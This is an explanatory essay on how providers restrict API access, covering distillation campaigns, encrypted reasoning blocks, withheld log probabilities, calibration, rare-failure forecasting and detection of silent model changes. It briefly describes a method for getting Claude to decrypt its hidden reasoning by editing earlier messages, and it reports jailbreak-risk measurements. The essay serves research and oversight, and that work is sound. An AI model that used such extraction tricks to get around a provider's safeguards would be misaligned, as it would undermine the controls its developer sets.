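Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it to acquire abilities that someone else paid to develop. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

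Anthropic argues that distillation threatens more than its business, because a distilled model can acquire dangerous capabilities without the safeguards that came with them. Its evidence of distillation campaigns comes from its own records, such as internet addresses and account details. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between such campaigns and standard industry practice is blurred. In July 2026, 235 companies signed an open letter asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with misappropriation, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI signed later. Anthropic did not, and three days after the letter it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

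Log probabilities would make distillation more efficient. A single sampled token gives the student model only the teacher model's output, while a list of probabilities also shows how likely the alternatives were. Finlayson and colleagues, guessing from outside the companies, suggested in 2024 that preventing abuse might be one reason why APIs returned only the top few values, along with the cost of sending the whole list. The campaigns that Anthropic describes went ahead without log probabilities, which Claude does not return.

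#### Preserved thinking

A change that Anthropic calls preserved thinking is the clearest case of a provider restricting user control because of distillation. Claude's reasoning reaches the user's program in encrypted blocks, and the program sends them back with each new message so that Claude can build on its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user could get Claude to decrypt and print that reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) showed that outsiders could recover the reasoning in encrypted blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

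The API now rejects a request if the user has changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools or any earlier message since Claude produced the block. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, this rule covers every account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation abuse among new accounts. By default, a researcher with an older account can therefore still edit conversations on those four models without getting an error.

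Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier messages has legitimate uses, and offers a way round the error. Developers can tell the API to drop the affected blocks. The request then succeeds, and the response lists the dropped blocks, but Claude answers without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap because it can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes. It has also added approved ways to shorten a long conversation or change its tools without invalidating the reasoning. These help developers more than researchers who want to know how Claude would continue if an earlier message had been different. Those researchers can still run the experiment, but they have to remove the reasoning as well as change the message.

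Further checks limit where a block can be used. On Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and both 5.2 models, a block works only in the original account and any accounts linked to it, which makes it harder for distillers to move their material after a ban. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, each model can also read blocks from only some of the others. Opus 5.5, for instance, cannot read those from Fable 5.1. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 may refuse requests that push it to reproduce its reasoning in the reply.

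A provider can also respond to distillation by treating accounts differently, depending on who is asking and how often. For example, customers who used Claude 4 models through Amazon's cloud service could ask their account team for the full reasoning, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*. But approved access can also be abused. Anthropic lists educational accounts and security research programmes among the routes that distillers most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it has tightened verification for both. Volume is also an unreliable warning sign, because sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average only about 700 per account, which one researcher running a benchmark could easily exceed.

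### Reasoning models and product design

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* taught developers to use it to format data and keep Claude in character during role-play. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says the company ended prefilling because models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses no longer need it. Anthropic now recommends structured outputs, a feature that makes the reply follow a pattern the developer has defined, for data in a fixed format. It recommends plain instructions for skipping preambles, and says developers no longer need prefilling to avoid mistaken refusals because Claude has become much better at judging when to refuse.

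This explains why most customers can manage without prefilling, but not why Anthropic blocked it, since companies often keep old features for the few people who still use them. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. OpenAI staff have made a safety argument against prefilling, and Anthropic may well agree with it, but neither of these Anthropic guides gives safety as the reason.

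Reasoning is another possible explanation, though it fits the evidence poorly. If a model reasons before it answers, a user who supplies the first words of the answer either skips the reasoning or commits the model to an opening that its reasoning may not support. But Anthropic blocked prefilling in February 2026, when users could still switch reasoning off, and Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reject prefills even though their reasoning is optional. Reasoning also doesn't explain which models accept forced tool use, which requires the model to call an outside program instead of replying in text. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 both always reason, but only Fable 5 accepts it. Reasoning may make these controls awkward to support, but evidently not impossible.

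Anthropic again advises using prompts in place of sampling controls. AI Beat (2026), a technology site, quotes the Opus 4.7 migration guide as telling developers to leave the settings out and "use prompting to guide the model's behavior". The site also says Anthropic considered the settings a poor way to control behaviour, though it does not quote the company on this. Prompting is a reasonable substitute for raising the temperature to get livelier prose, but not for setting it to zero to make an experiment more repeatable.

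Reasoning gives a better explanation for OpenAI's rule that log probabilities and custom sampling settings work only with reasoning off, although this too is an inference. When a model reasons first, the log probability of its answer depends on the reasoning it happened to produce. The overall probability of an answer $a$ is an average over every possible line of reasoning $r$:

$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(a \mid r)$$

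Suppose the model says "yes" with a probability of 0.99 after 70% of its lines of reasoning, and with a probability of 0.02 after the other 30%. Its overall probability of saying "yes" is about 0.70, but a single request would return either 0.99 or 0.02. A provider could reasonably worry that customers would misread such numbers. But it could return them with a warning instead of withholding them, since a researcher can estimate the overall probability by repeating the request and averaging the results.

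### Gemini's missing log probabilities

Google promoted log probabilities in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, promising "unprecedented insight" and declaring that the model's reasoning was no longer a black box. Users later reported in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning log probabilities around 24 October 2025. One looked for an announcement and found none. The feature still worked through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses.

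In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that log probabilities had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro in Vertex AI until the day of the post. Hsiao's list shows no log probabilities for either model, but Hsiao may have accessed the models by a different route or tested them after the change. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the user J_Kvt asked Google whether the absence was a bug or a deliberate decision.

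The few clues to Google's motive are inconclusive. A user in *Get logprobs at output token level* posted an error message showing that Google once capped daily requests with log probabilities, and the user hit the cap after three. Google might have set the cap because it was worried about extraction or because it was short of computing capacity. According to a user's post in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Google's newer Interactions API leaves out the log probability settings, which could reflect a policy or just unfinished work. Approved researchers might reasonably ask for an exception if Google is worried about distillation, but if the feature was too expensive to maintain for a small number of users, they would need to persuade Google that it is worth the cost.

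## What do calibration and evaluation lose without log probabilities?

Without log probabilities, researchers can still ask a model how sure it is, or send the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. How well these methods work depends on what the researchers want to know. For grading summaries or checking claims against a source, the model's stated confidence is now a workable substitute. For estimating how often a model does something rare, counting can take a hundred thousand requests where one might have been enough with log probabilities. Linguists who compare the probabilities of sentences have no real substitute, because asking a model about a sentence doesn't measure the probability it assigns to that sentence.

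### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. This matters to anyone who has to decide which answers to check by hand. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

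$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. (Papers differ in how they draw the bins and average the gaps, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.)

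A low calibration error doesn't make the confidence useful. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, point out that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though its confidence never helps anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The random guesser scores 0.25. The model in the earlier example gets the same score because its overconfidence offsets its higher accuracy.

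When an answer is a single token, its log probability gives the model's confidence directly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter. They used letters because the probability of a freely worded answer is split among many phrasings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". For open questions, they let the model write an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and used the probability of the token "True" as its confidence.

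"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" found that its largest model, which had 52 billion parameters and was trained only to predict text, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Models also trained on human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply people prefer, looked overconfident. Raising the temperature to 2.5 corrected most of this. Between two options, that adjustment turns a probability of 95% into 76%. Anyone who has the log probabilities can do the same calculation afterwards, even if the API doesn't let them change the temperature.

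A year later, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. On a set of science questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.219 using estimated token probabilities, 0.201 when it stated a confidence for a single answer, and 0.056 when it listed four possible answers with a probability for each. The benefit was less consistent for Llama 2.

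The closed models returned no log probabilities, so this result does not show that stated confidence beats them. Tian and colleagues instead estimated each probability from ten replies, which can only give multiples of 0.1. Using twenty replies on GPT-3.5 Turbo made little difference, so coarse counting is probably not the main explanation for the result. The estimates for Claude also used its default top-p of 0.7, which overstates the probability of its most likely answer.

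Correcting a model's probabilities also doesn't correct how confident its wording sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models kept choosing emphatic over hedged wording even at the maximum temperature. The paper also examined a reward model, which scores replies during training on human feedback. The reward model gave plain statements an average of 4.0, emphatic ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9, so training with it would discourage a model from expressing doubt.

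### The price of counting

If a model does something with probability $p$ and a researcher counts how often it happens in $N$ tries, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Suppose the researcher will accept a relative error of $r$, such as 0.1 for 10%. Setting the standard error equal to $rp$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$N \approx \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

| True probability | Requests needed for a 10% relative error |
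|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | About 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | About 100 million |

Even then, the estimate will be off by more than 10% about a third of the time, because the formula allows for only one standard error. Getting within 10% in 95% of cases takes nearly four times as many requests. A 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 event at least once takes about 3,000 requests.

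One log probability can replace all of these requests if the behaviour depends on a single token and that token is in the top-k list. A token with a probability of 0.001 may well be missing from a list of five. The researcher then learns only an upper limit on its probability, which can't exceed the probability of the last listed token or the total probability left over by the listed tokens.

Log probabilities can greatly reduce the number of requests needed, even for ordinary questions. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) put two questions from an American election survey to GPT-4 while assigning it each of 395 demographic profiles. They needed only 790 requests, because one request per profile and question gave them the probabilities of all the answer options. Estimating those probabilities by counting 1,000 replies for each combination would have taken 790,000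 requests. They found that GPT-4 concentrated too heavily on each group's most common answer and left out minority opinions. Showing that an opinion is nearly absent requires measuring a small probability, and counting is least efficient for small probabilities.

Hidden reasoning makes log probabilities less valuable, because each value depends on the reasoning that came before it. In the earlier example, the model's "yes" is nearly certain after some lines of reasoning and very unlikely after others. Averaging the probabilities over repeated requests would take only about 6% fewer requests than counting the yeses for the same precision, because almost all the variation comes from the reasoning, and log probabilities for the answer don't reduce it.

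OpenAI provides log probabilities only with reasoning off, so they remain available where they save the most requests. But researchers often want to study the model as people use it. In *Evaluate confidence on GPT-5 response*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had estimated confidence from GPT-4's log probabilities found that GPT-5 did the task better but returned no log probabilities. One reply suggested running several trials and checking whether the answers agreed. It also suggested having another model look for hesitation in GPT-5's reasoning summaries, but warned that success was speculative.

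### Rare behaviours

Safety testers care about small probabilities because a model that handles billions of requests will sometimes do very unlikely things. A test with a thousand queries may show no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict failures that such a test is too small to reveal. For each query, they measured the probability of a particular harmful output, even if the model would nearly always refuse. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rose as the number of queries grew, and extended the trend.

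The method assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries $n$:

$$-\log p_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants $C$ and $k$ come from a line fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a log probability of −8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has −4. Each tenfold increase in queries halves the log probability, so the method predicts −2 for 10,000 queries and −1 for 100,000. As probabilities, these four values are about 0.0003, 0.02, 0.14 and 0.37. The developer would learn that one of 100,000 queries will probably succeed more than a third of the time, although the worst query in the test succeeds only 2% of the time.

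Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict how risky the worst query would be among up to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

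Log probabilities reduced the computation this required. For each substance, the team scored one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model for each query. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words, and the score for one sentence doesn't cover them. To include other wordings, the team had to sample at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. They did this only on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The predictions remained accurate, so the method doesn't strictly require log probabilities.

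An outsider could therefore use it on a model that returns only text, but it would cost much more and be worse at measuring small probabilities, since an output with a probability far below 1 in 100 rarely appears in 100 replies. The team suggests some ways to save money, such as dropping queries early if they are unlikely to be among the riskiest. Most of the team works at Anthropic, and the main experiments used Claude models. Anthropic has never offered customers log probabilities for these models, so outsiders cannot repeat those experiments as the team ran them.

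The predictions also depend on future queries resembling the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model's replies send queries that don't, and log probabilities don't correct for this.

### Noise in benchmark scores

Log probabilities can also make ordinary test scores more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of error in a benchmark score. The benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it might have asked, and the model may get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. If $x$ is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, the variance of its average score on $n$ questions is

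$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{n}$$

The variance of a model's scores across questions has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from luck in the answers. A researcher who reads the probability of the correct answer, instead of grading one sampled answer, removes the second part. If the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6, so the variance falls by two thirds. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, the standard error falls from 1.6 percentage points to 0.9.

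Without log probabilities, researchers can ask the model each question several times and average the results. In the same example, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and six reduce it by five ninths. With more answers, the reduction approaches two thirds but never reaches it.

The difference matters more when researchers compare two models on the same questions. Suppose that both models have evenly spread chances, with a correlation of 0.5, and that the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. By Miller's formula, this takes about 730 questions with log probabilities and about 3,630 with one sampled answer per question. (Miller's own example gives 969 for the first figure because it puts the variance of the difference at 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12.)

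Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as an easier way to remove the luck. At zero, a model that had a 60% chance of getting a true-or-false question right will always get it right, and one that had a 40% chance will always get it wrong. In the evenly spread example, this triples the first term from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the two original terms combined, so the researcher gains nothing. It can also shift the average score, which rises from 67% to 75% in another of Miller's examples.

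How much log probabilities help depends on the model and the benchmark. If a model is nearly certain of every answer, chance has little effect on its score, so there is little noise for log probabilities to remove. The method also works only when the model answers without reasoning first. For other questions, Miller recommends sampling repeated answers, so researchers who test today's models with reasoning on would lose little here.

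### Verbalized confidence as a substitute

Researchers often use one language model to grade another's output. A judge model that has to rate texts from 1 to 5 tends to use only a few of the numbers, which makes it hard to rank the texts. G-Eval, a method from 2023, uses log probabilities to get a finer score. It averages the possible ratings, weighting each by its token probability:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,p(s)$$

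If the judge gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5, the score is 3.8. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 4.2. The most likely written rating is 4 in both cases, so a researcher who sees only the text would probably treat the two as equal.

In September 2026, Hsiao reported a test of whether judges still need log probabilities. It covered 18 models and three benchmarks, though not every model was run on every benchmark. SummEval has expert ratings of news summaries, AggreFact tests whether a source supports a claim, and HelpSteer2 has human ratings of chatbot replies. The baseline prompt asked for a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and explained what each range of confidence meant. The improved prompt also warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue both sides before deciding.

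On AggreFact, the new prompt reduced the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 8.9% to 3.8%, or from 9.1% to 3.3% in the paper's full table of results, which also covers these models:

| Model | Calibration error, baseline prompt | Calibration error, improved prompt | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.4% | −2.4 |
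| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 7.6% | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% | −0.3 |

Sonnet 4.5 is a favourable example, since most of the newer models improved by only two to four points. Most of the improvement came from the warning. On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the warning alone gave better calibration than the warning combined with the debate. The older models became less accurate under the new prompt, while the newer ones held steady or improved slightly.

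All of these figures come from verbalized confidence, so they show the effect of a better prompt, not of log probabilities. Hsiao compared verbalized confidence with G-Eval only on SummEval, and only on the four GPT models in the study that returned log probabilities. The comparison used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Agreement between the judge's verbalized scores and the experts' ratings rose steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while the agreement of G-Eval's scores fluctuated. On the qualities that the experts themselves disagreed about more, such as relevance, G-Eval did better with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and verbalized confidence did better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

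Four models from one company are weak evidence for a general change. The models also had different tasks under the two methods, giving a rating with G-Eval's prompt and a true-or-false verdict with the others. OpenAI had reduced the number of log probabilities from twenty to five by the time of GPT-5.2, which may have put G-Eval at a disadvantage. The study uses Kendall's tau, which measures ranking, so it doesn't compare the calibration of the two methods.

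Still, the results are good evidence that people who use models as judges can manage without log probabilities. A prompt that works on GPT, Claude and Gemini is more useful to them than a method that works on only one of the three. Hsiao's conclusion covers judges that assess one text at a time in a single request, but not mathematics, coding or choosing between two answers.

Verbalized confidence is less suitable for studying the model itself. Hsiao's prompt improves the judge's calibration largely by telling it that it is overconfident. That is fine for a judge, but measuring the model's original confidence requires a method whose results don't change with the wording of the request. A scale from 0 to 100 also can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, or register the small shifts in probability that may reveal a change in a served model.

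### Comparing sentences

Linguists use log probabilities to study what a model has learned about a language. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. A researcher can read the two probabilities directly or ask the model which word should come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue that these are different measurements. Asking the model also tests whether it can report its own predictions, not only whether those predictions are right.

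"Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models" (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions in a prompt. It tested three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series and three open-weight Flan-T5 models on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), judging whether a single sentence was good English, and choosing the better of two sentences. Reading the probabilities gave the best results in nearly every case. The two measurements also agreed less as the tasks and questions moved further from simple next-word prediction. A model that answers a grammar question wrongly may therefore still have learned the rule.

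Hu and Levy relied on log probabilities even when they asked a model questions. To find out whether it judged a sentence to be good English, they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and ignored the written answer. A researcher who gets only text has to use the written answer, which is a cruder form of questioning, and questioning was already the weaker measurement in this study.

The models in the study are several generations old, and Hu and Levy gave them no worked examples, which might have helped. Newer models may be much better at answering questions about grammar. But to find out whether asking a model is now an adequate substitute for measuring its log probabilities, researchers would have to do both on the same model, which is no longer possible with most leading closed models. OpenAI stopped returning log probabilities for arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct two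 days before a conference accepted the paper.

More recent work extends the approach beyond grammar. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, measures surprisal, which is the log probability with its sign reversed, so that unlikely tokens have high values. The prompt asks for a rating and stops just before the number. Katz then reads the surprisal of every point on the scale. The lowest point on the resulting curve is the model's preferred rating, and the shape of the curve shows how strong the preference is. Entropy sums this up in one number:

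$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Suppose the ratings 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80 for one text, and 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30 for another. The most likely rating is 5 for both, but the entropy is 0.74 for the first and 1.49 for the second, close to the maximum of 1.61, so the second text might be worth having a person review.

In one of Katz's tests, models rated how strongly a statement expressed cause and effect. For "Students who study more tend to get better grades", the curves were lowest in the middle of the scale, which is reasonable for a statement that may or may not be causal. But low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, confidently gave a software bug the lowest possible score for being technological.

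Training can also distort the curves. On 30 pairs of figurative and literal passages, a 14-billion-parameter model told the two apart 95% of the time on a five-point scale, while the version trained to follow instructions did so 67% of the time. Katz describes these small test sets as a proof of concept, and in some tasks the "correct" ratings came from a single researcher.

Katz ran all the tests on open-weight Qwen2.5 models. Some of the tests used a nine-point scale, which requires the log probabilities of nine particular tokens, so an API that returns only the top five could not supply all nine.

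## Can outsiders still check which model an API serves?

With log probabilities, an outsider can detect very small changes to a model for about 14 cents a year. Without log probabilities, outsiders can still catch a reseller that swaps in a different model, but they often miss subtler changes. The cheapest text-only substitute requires setting the temperature and seeing the first token the model writes, and Anthropic's API normally allows neither for Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

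### Why it matters

A provider can change a model without changing its name. It might add safety training after a new jailbreak, or quantize the model (store its weights with fewer digits) to save memory. Changes can also be accidental. Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

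If a researcher repeats a jailbreak test and gets a different result, the first result may have been wrong or the model may have changed. A regulator has a similar problem, because a compliance test covers only the model that the API served on the day of the test.

Resellers add another risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) found 187 research papers that had used "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to closed models. It tested three of these services. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each reseller. On one jailbreak, the model's average harmfulness score was 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety researcher using a reseller would have underestimated how dangerous the jailbreak was.

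Zhang and colleagues also ran a fingerprinting test, which compares a model's replies with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider), 11 looked like a different model from the one advertised. At two services, the model advertised as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. A fingerprint isn't proof, but when the team tried the test on models whose identity they knew, it flagged correctly labeled endpoints as mismatches only 3% of the time.

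Outsiders can check whether an endpoint has changed by comparing its replies with earlier ones. To check whether it serves the advertised model, they need a trusted copy for comparison, such as downloaded weights or the developer's own API. When the developer of a closed model is also the one serving it, outsiders have no independent copy, so they can look for changes but can't confirm which model was served originally.

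### Comparing written replies

The obvious check is to send the same prompts to the suspect endpoint and a trusted copy of the model, and compare the replies. Because a model usually gives different replies to the same prompt, the tester has to find out whether replies from different sources differ more than replies from the same source.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. They line up two replies and count the positions at which they match. If $k$ is that count, $a$ and $a'$ are replies from the trusted copy, and $b$ and $b'$ are replies from the suspect endpoint, the test measures

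$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Suppose that, on average, two replies from the same source match at 20 positions, for either source, and two replies from different sources match at 15. Then $D$ = 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. If both sources served the same model, $D$ would be close to zero.

With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected a typical distortion, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed by as much as if the host had swapped in another company's model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts in the study, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that the company did not see the results before publication.)

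Each check cost less than a dollar, but the cost would add up for someone checking hundreds of endpoints every hour.

### Log probability tracking

Log probabilities make this kind of monitoring much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced the check to the prompt "x" and a one-token reply.

The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because they depend on the hardware and on what else the server is processing at the time. The tester therefore sends the request several times in each period and averages the log probabilities of each token. If a token is missing from one of the top-k lists, the tester fills in the lowest value on that list. The size of the change is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

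$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s average log probabilities in the first and second periods.

Suppose the API returns two tokens, and the tester sends three requests in each of two weeks:

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | −0.40, −0.42, −0.41 | −1.50, −1.46, −1.48 |
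| Week 2 | −0.46, −0.44, −0.45 | −1.38, −1.36, −1.40 |
| Averages | −0.41 and −0.45 | −1.48 and −1.38 |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The mean difference is 0.07. To check whether noise could explain it, the tester runs a permutation test, which pools the six requests, divides them into two groups of three in other ways and recalculates $S$ each time. If nothing changed between the weeks, the real division should look no more extreme than the others. There are 20 ways to divide the requests, and only the real division and the same division with the weeks swapped give a difference as large as 0.07. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

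With three requests per week, the p-value can never be lower than that, however large the change. With ten per week, there are 184,756 possible divisions, so the p-value can be as low as 0.00001. Someone who saw only the sampled tokens would need about 5,000 replies a week for an 80% chance of noticing the same change, because the first token's probability fell only from 66% to 64%.

#### Results on known changes

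To test their method, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They trained some versions a little further, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They compared the method with Model Equality Testing and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher change score than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

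| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Yearly cost of hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so tracking's clearer advantage is its price. The costs assume one request per prompt every hour, at GPT-4.1's prices. Log probability tracking was also far more sensitive to some small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions required a deletion of about 6% and Model Equality Testing required half the weights to be deleted. It also detected a single step of further training. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a cheaper kind of training that changes the model much less.

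#### Results on live APIs

The team then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. But most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host such models, so a majority is unsurprising.

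Nobody outside the companies knows how many real changes there were. To avoid false alarms, the team counted a change only if $S$ was greater than 1 and far above its usual level for that endpoint. A difference of 1 in log probability means that a token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The live monitoring would therefore have missed many small changes that the method caught in the laboratory. The method also can't identify the cause of a change, and one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the host converted tokens to text.

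The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Log probability tracking works only if the API returns log probabilities, and most don't. Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that replied to the team's requests, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also obstruct the method by rejecting requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though its own API still accepted them.

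### Border Inputs

Several members of the same team later developed a substitute that needs only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "Border Inputs", prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a low temperature, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and make the model give the same answer every time.

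If $d$ is the gap between the two leading tokens' logits, the softmax formula at temperature $T$ gives the first token a share of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose the tokens are exactly tied, so that each appears half the time at any temperature above zero. A small update to the model then raises the first token's logit by 0.02. The effect depends heavily on the temperature:

| Temperature | First token's share after the update | Replies needed before and after for an 80% chance of noticing |
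|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | About 157,000 |
| 0.1 | 55% | About 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 88% | About 20 |

If the gap had been 2 instead of zero, the model would have written the first token almost every time at temperature 0.01, before and after the update, and the tester would have learned nothing. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to almost any small change grows without limit on prompts with a tie and disappears on all others.

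Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round the logits, and noise on the server can tip a near-tie either way. To find suitable prompts, the team sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps the ones that produce more than one answer. They then sample each of these 50 times to learn its normal mix of answers. To check for a change later, they send five of these prompts three times each.

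Sending each prompt three times is enough only because there are five prompts. An unchanged prompt with a 50–50 split gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, so testing with a single prompt would cause many false alarms. The chance that all five prompts give three identical answers is about 1 in 1,000.

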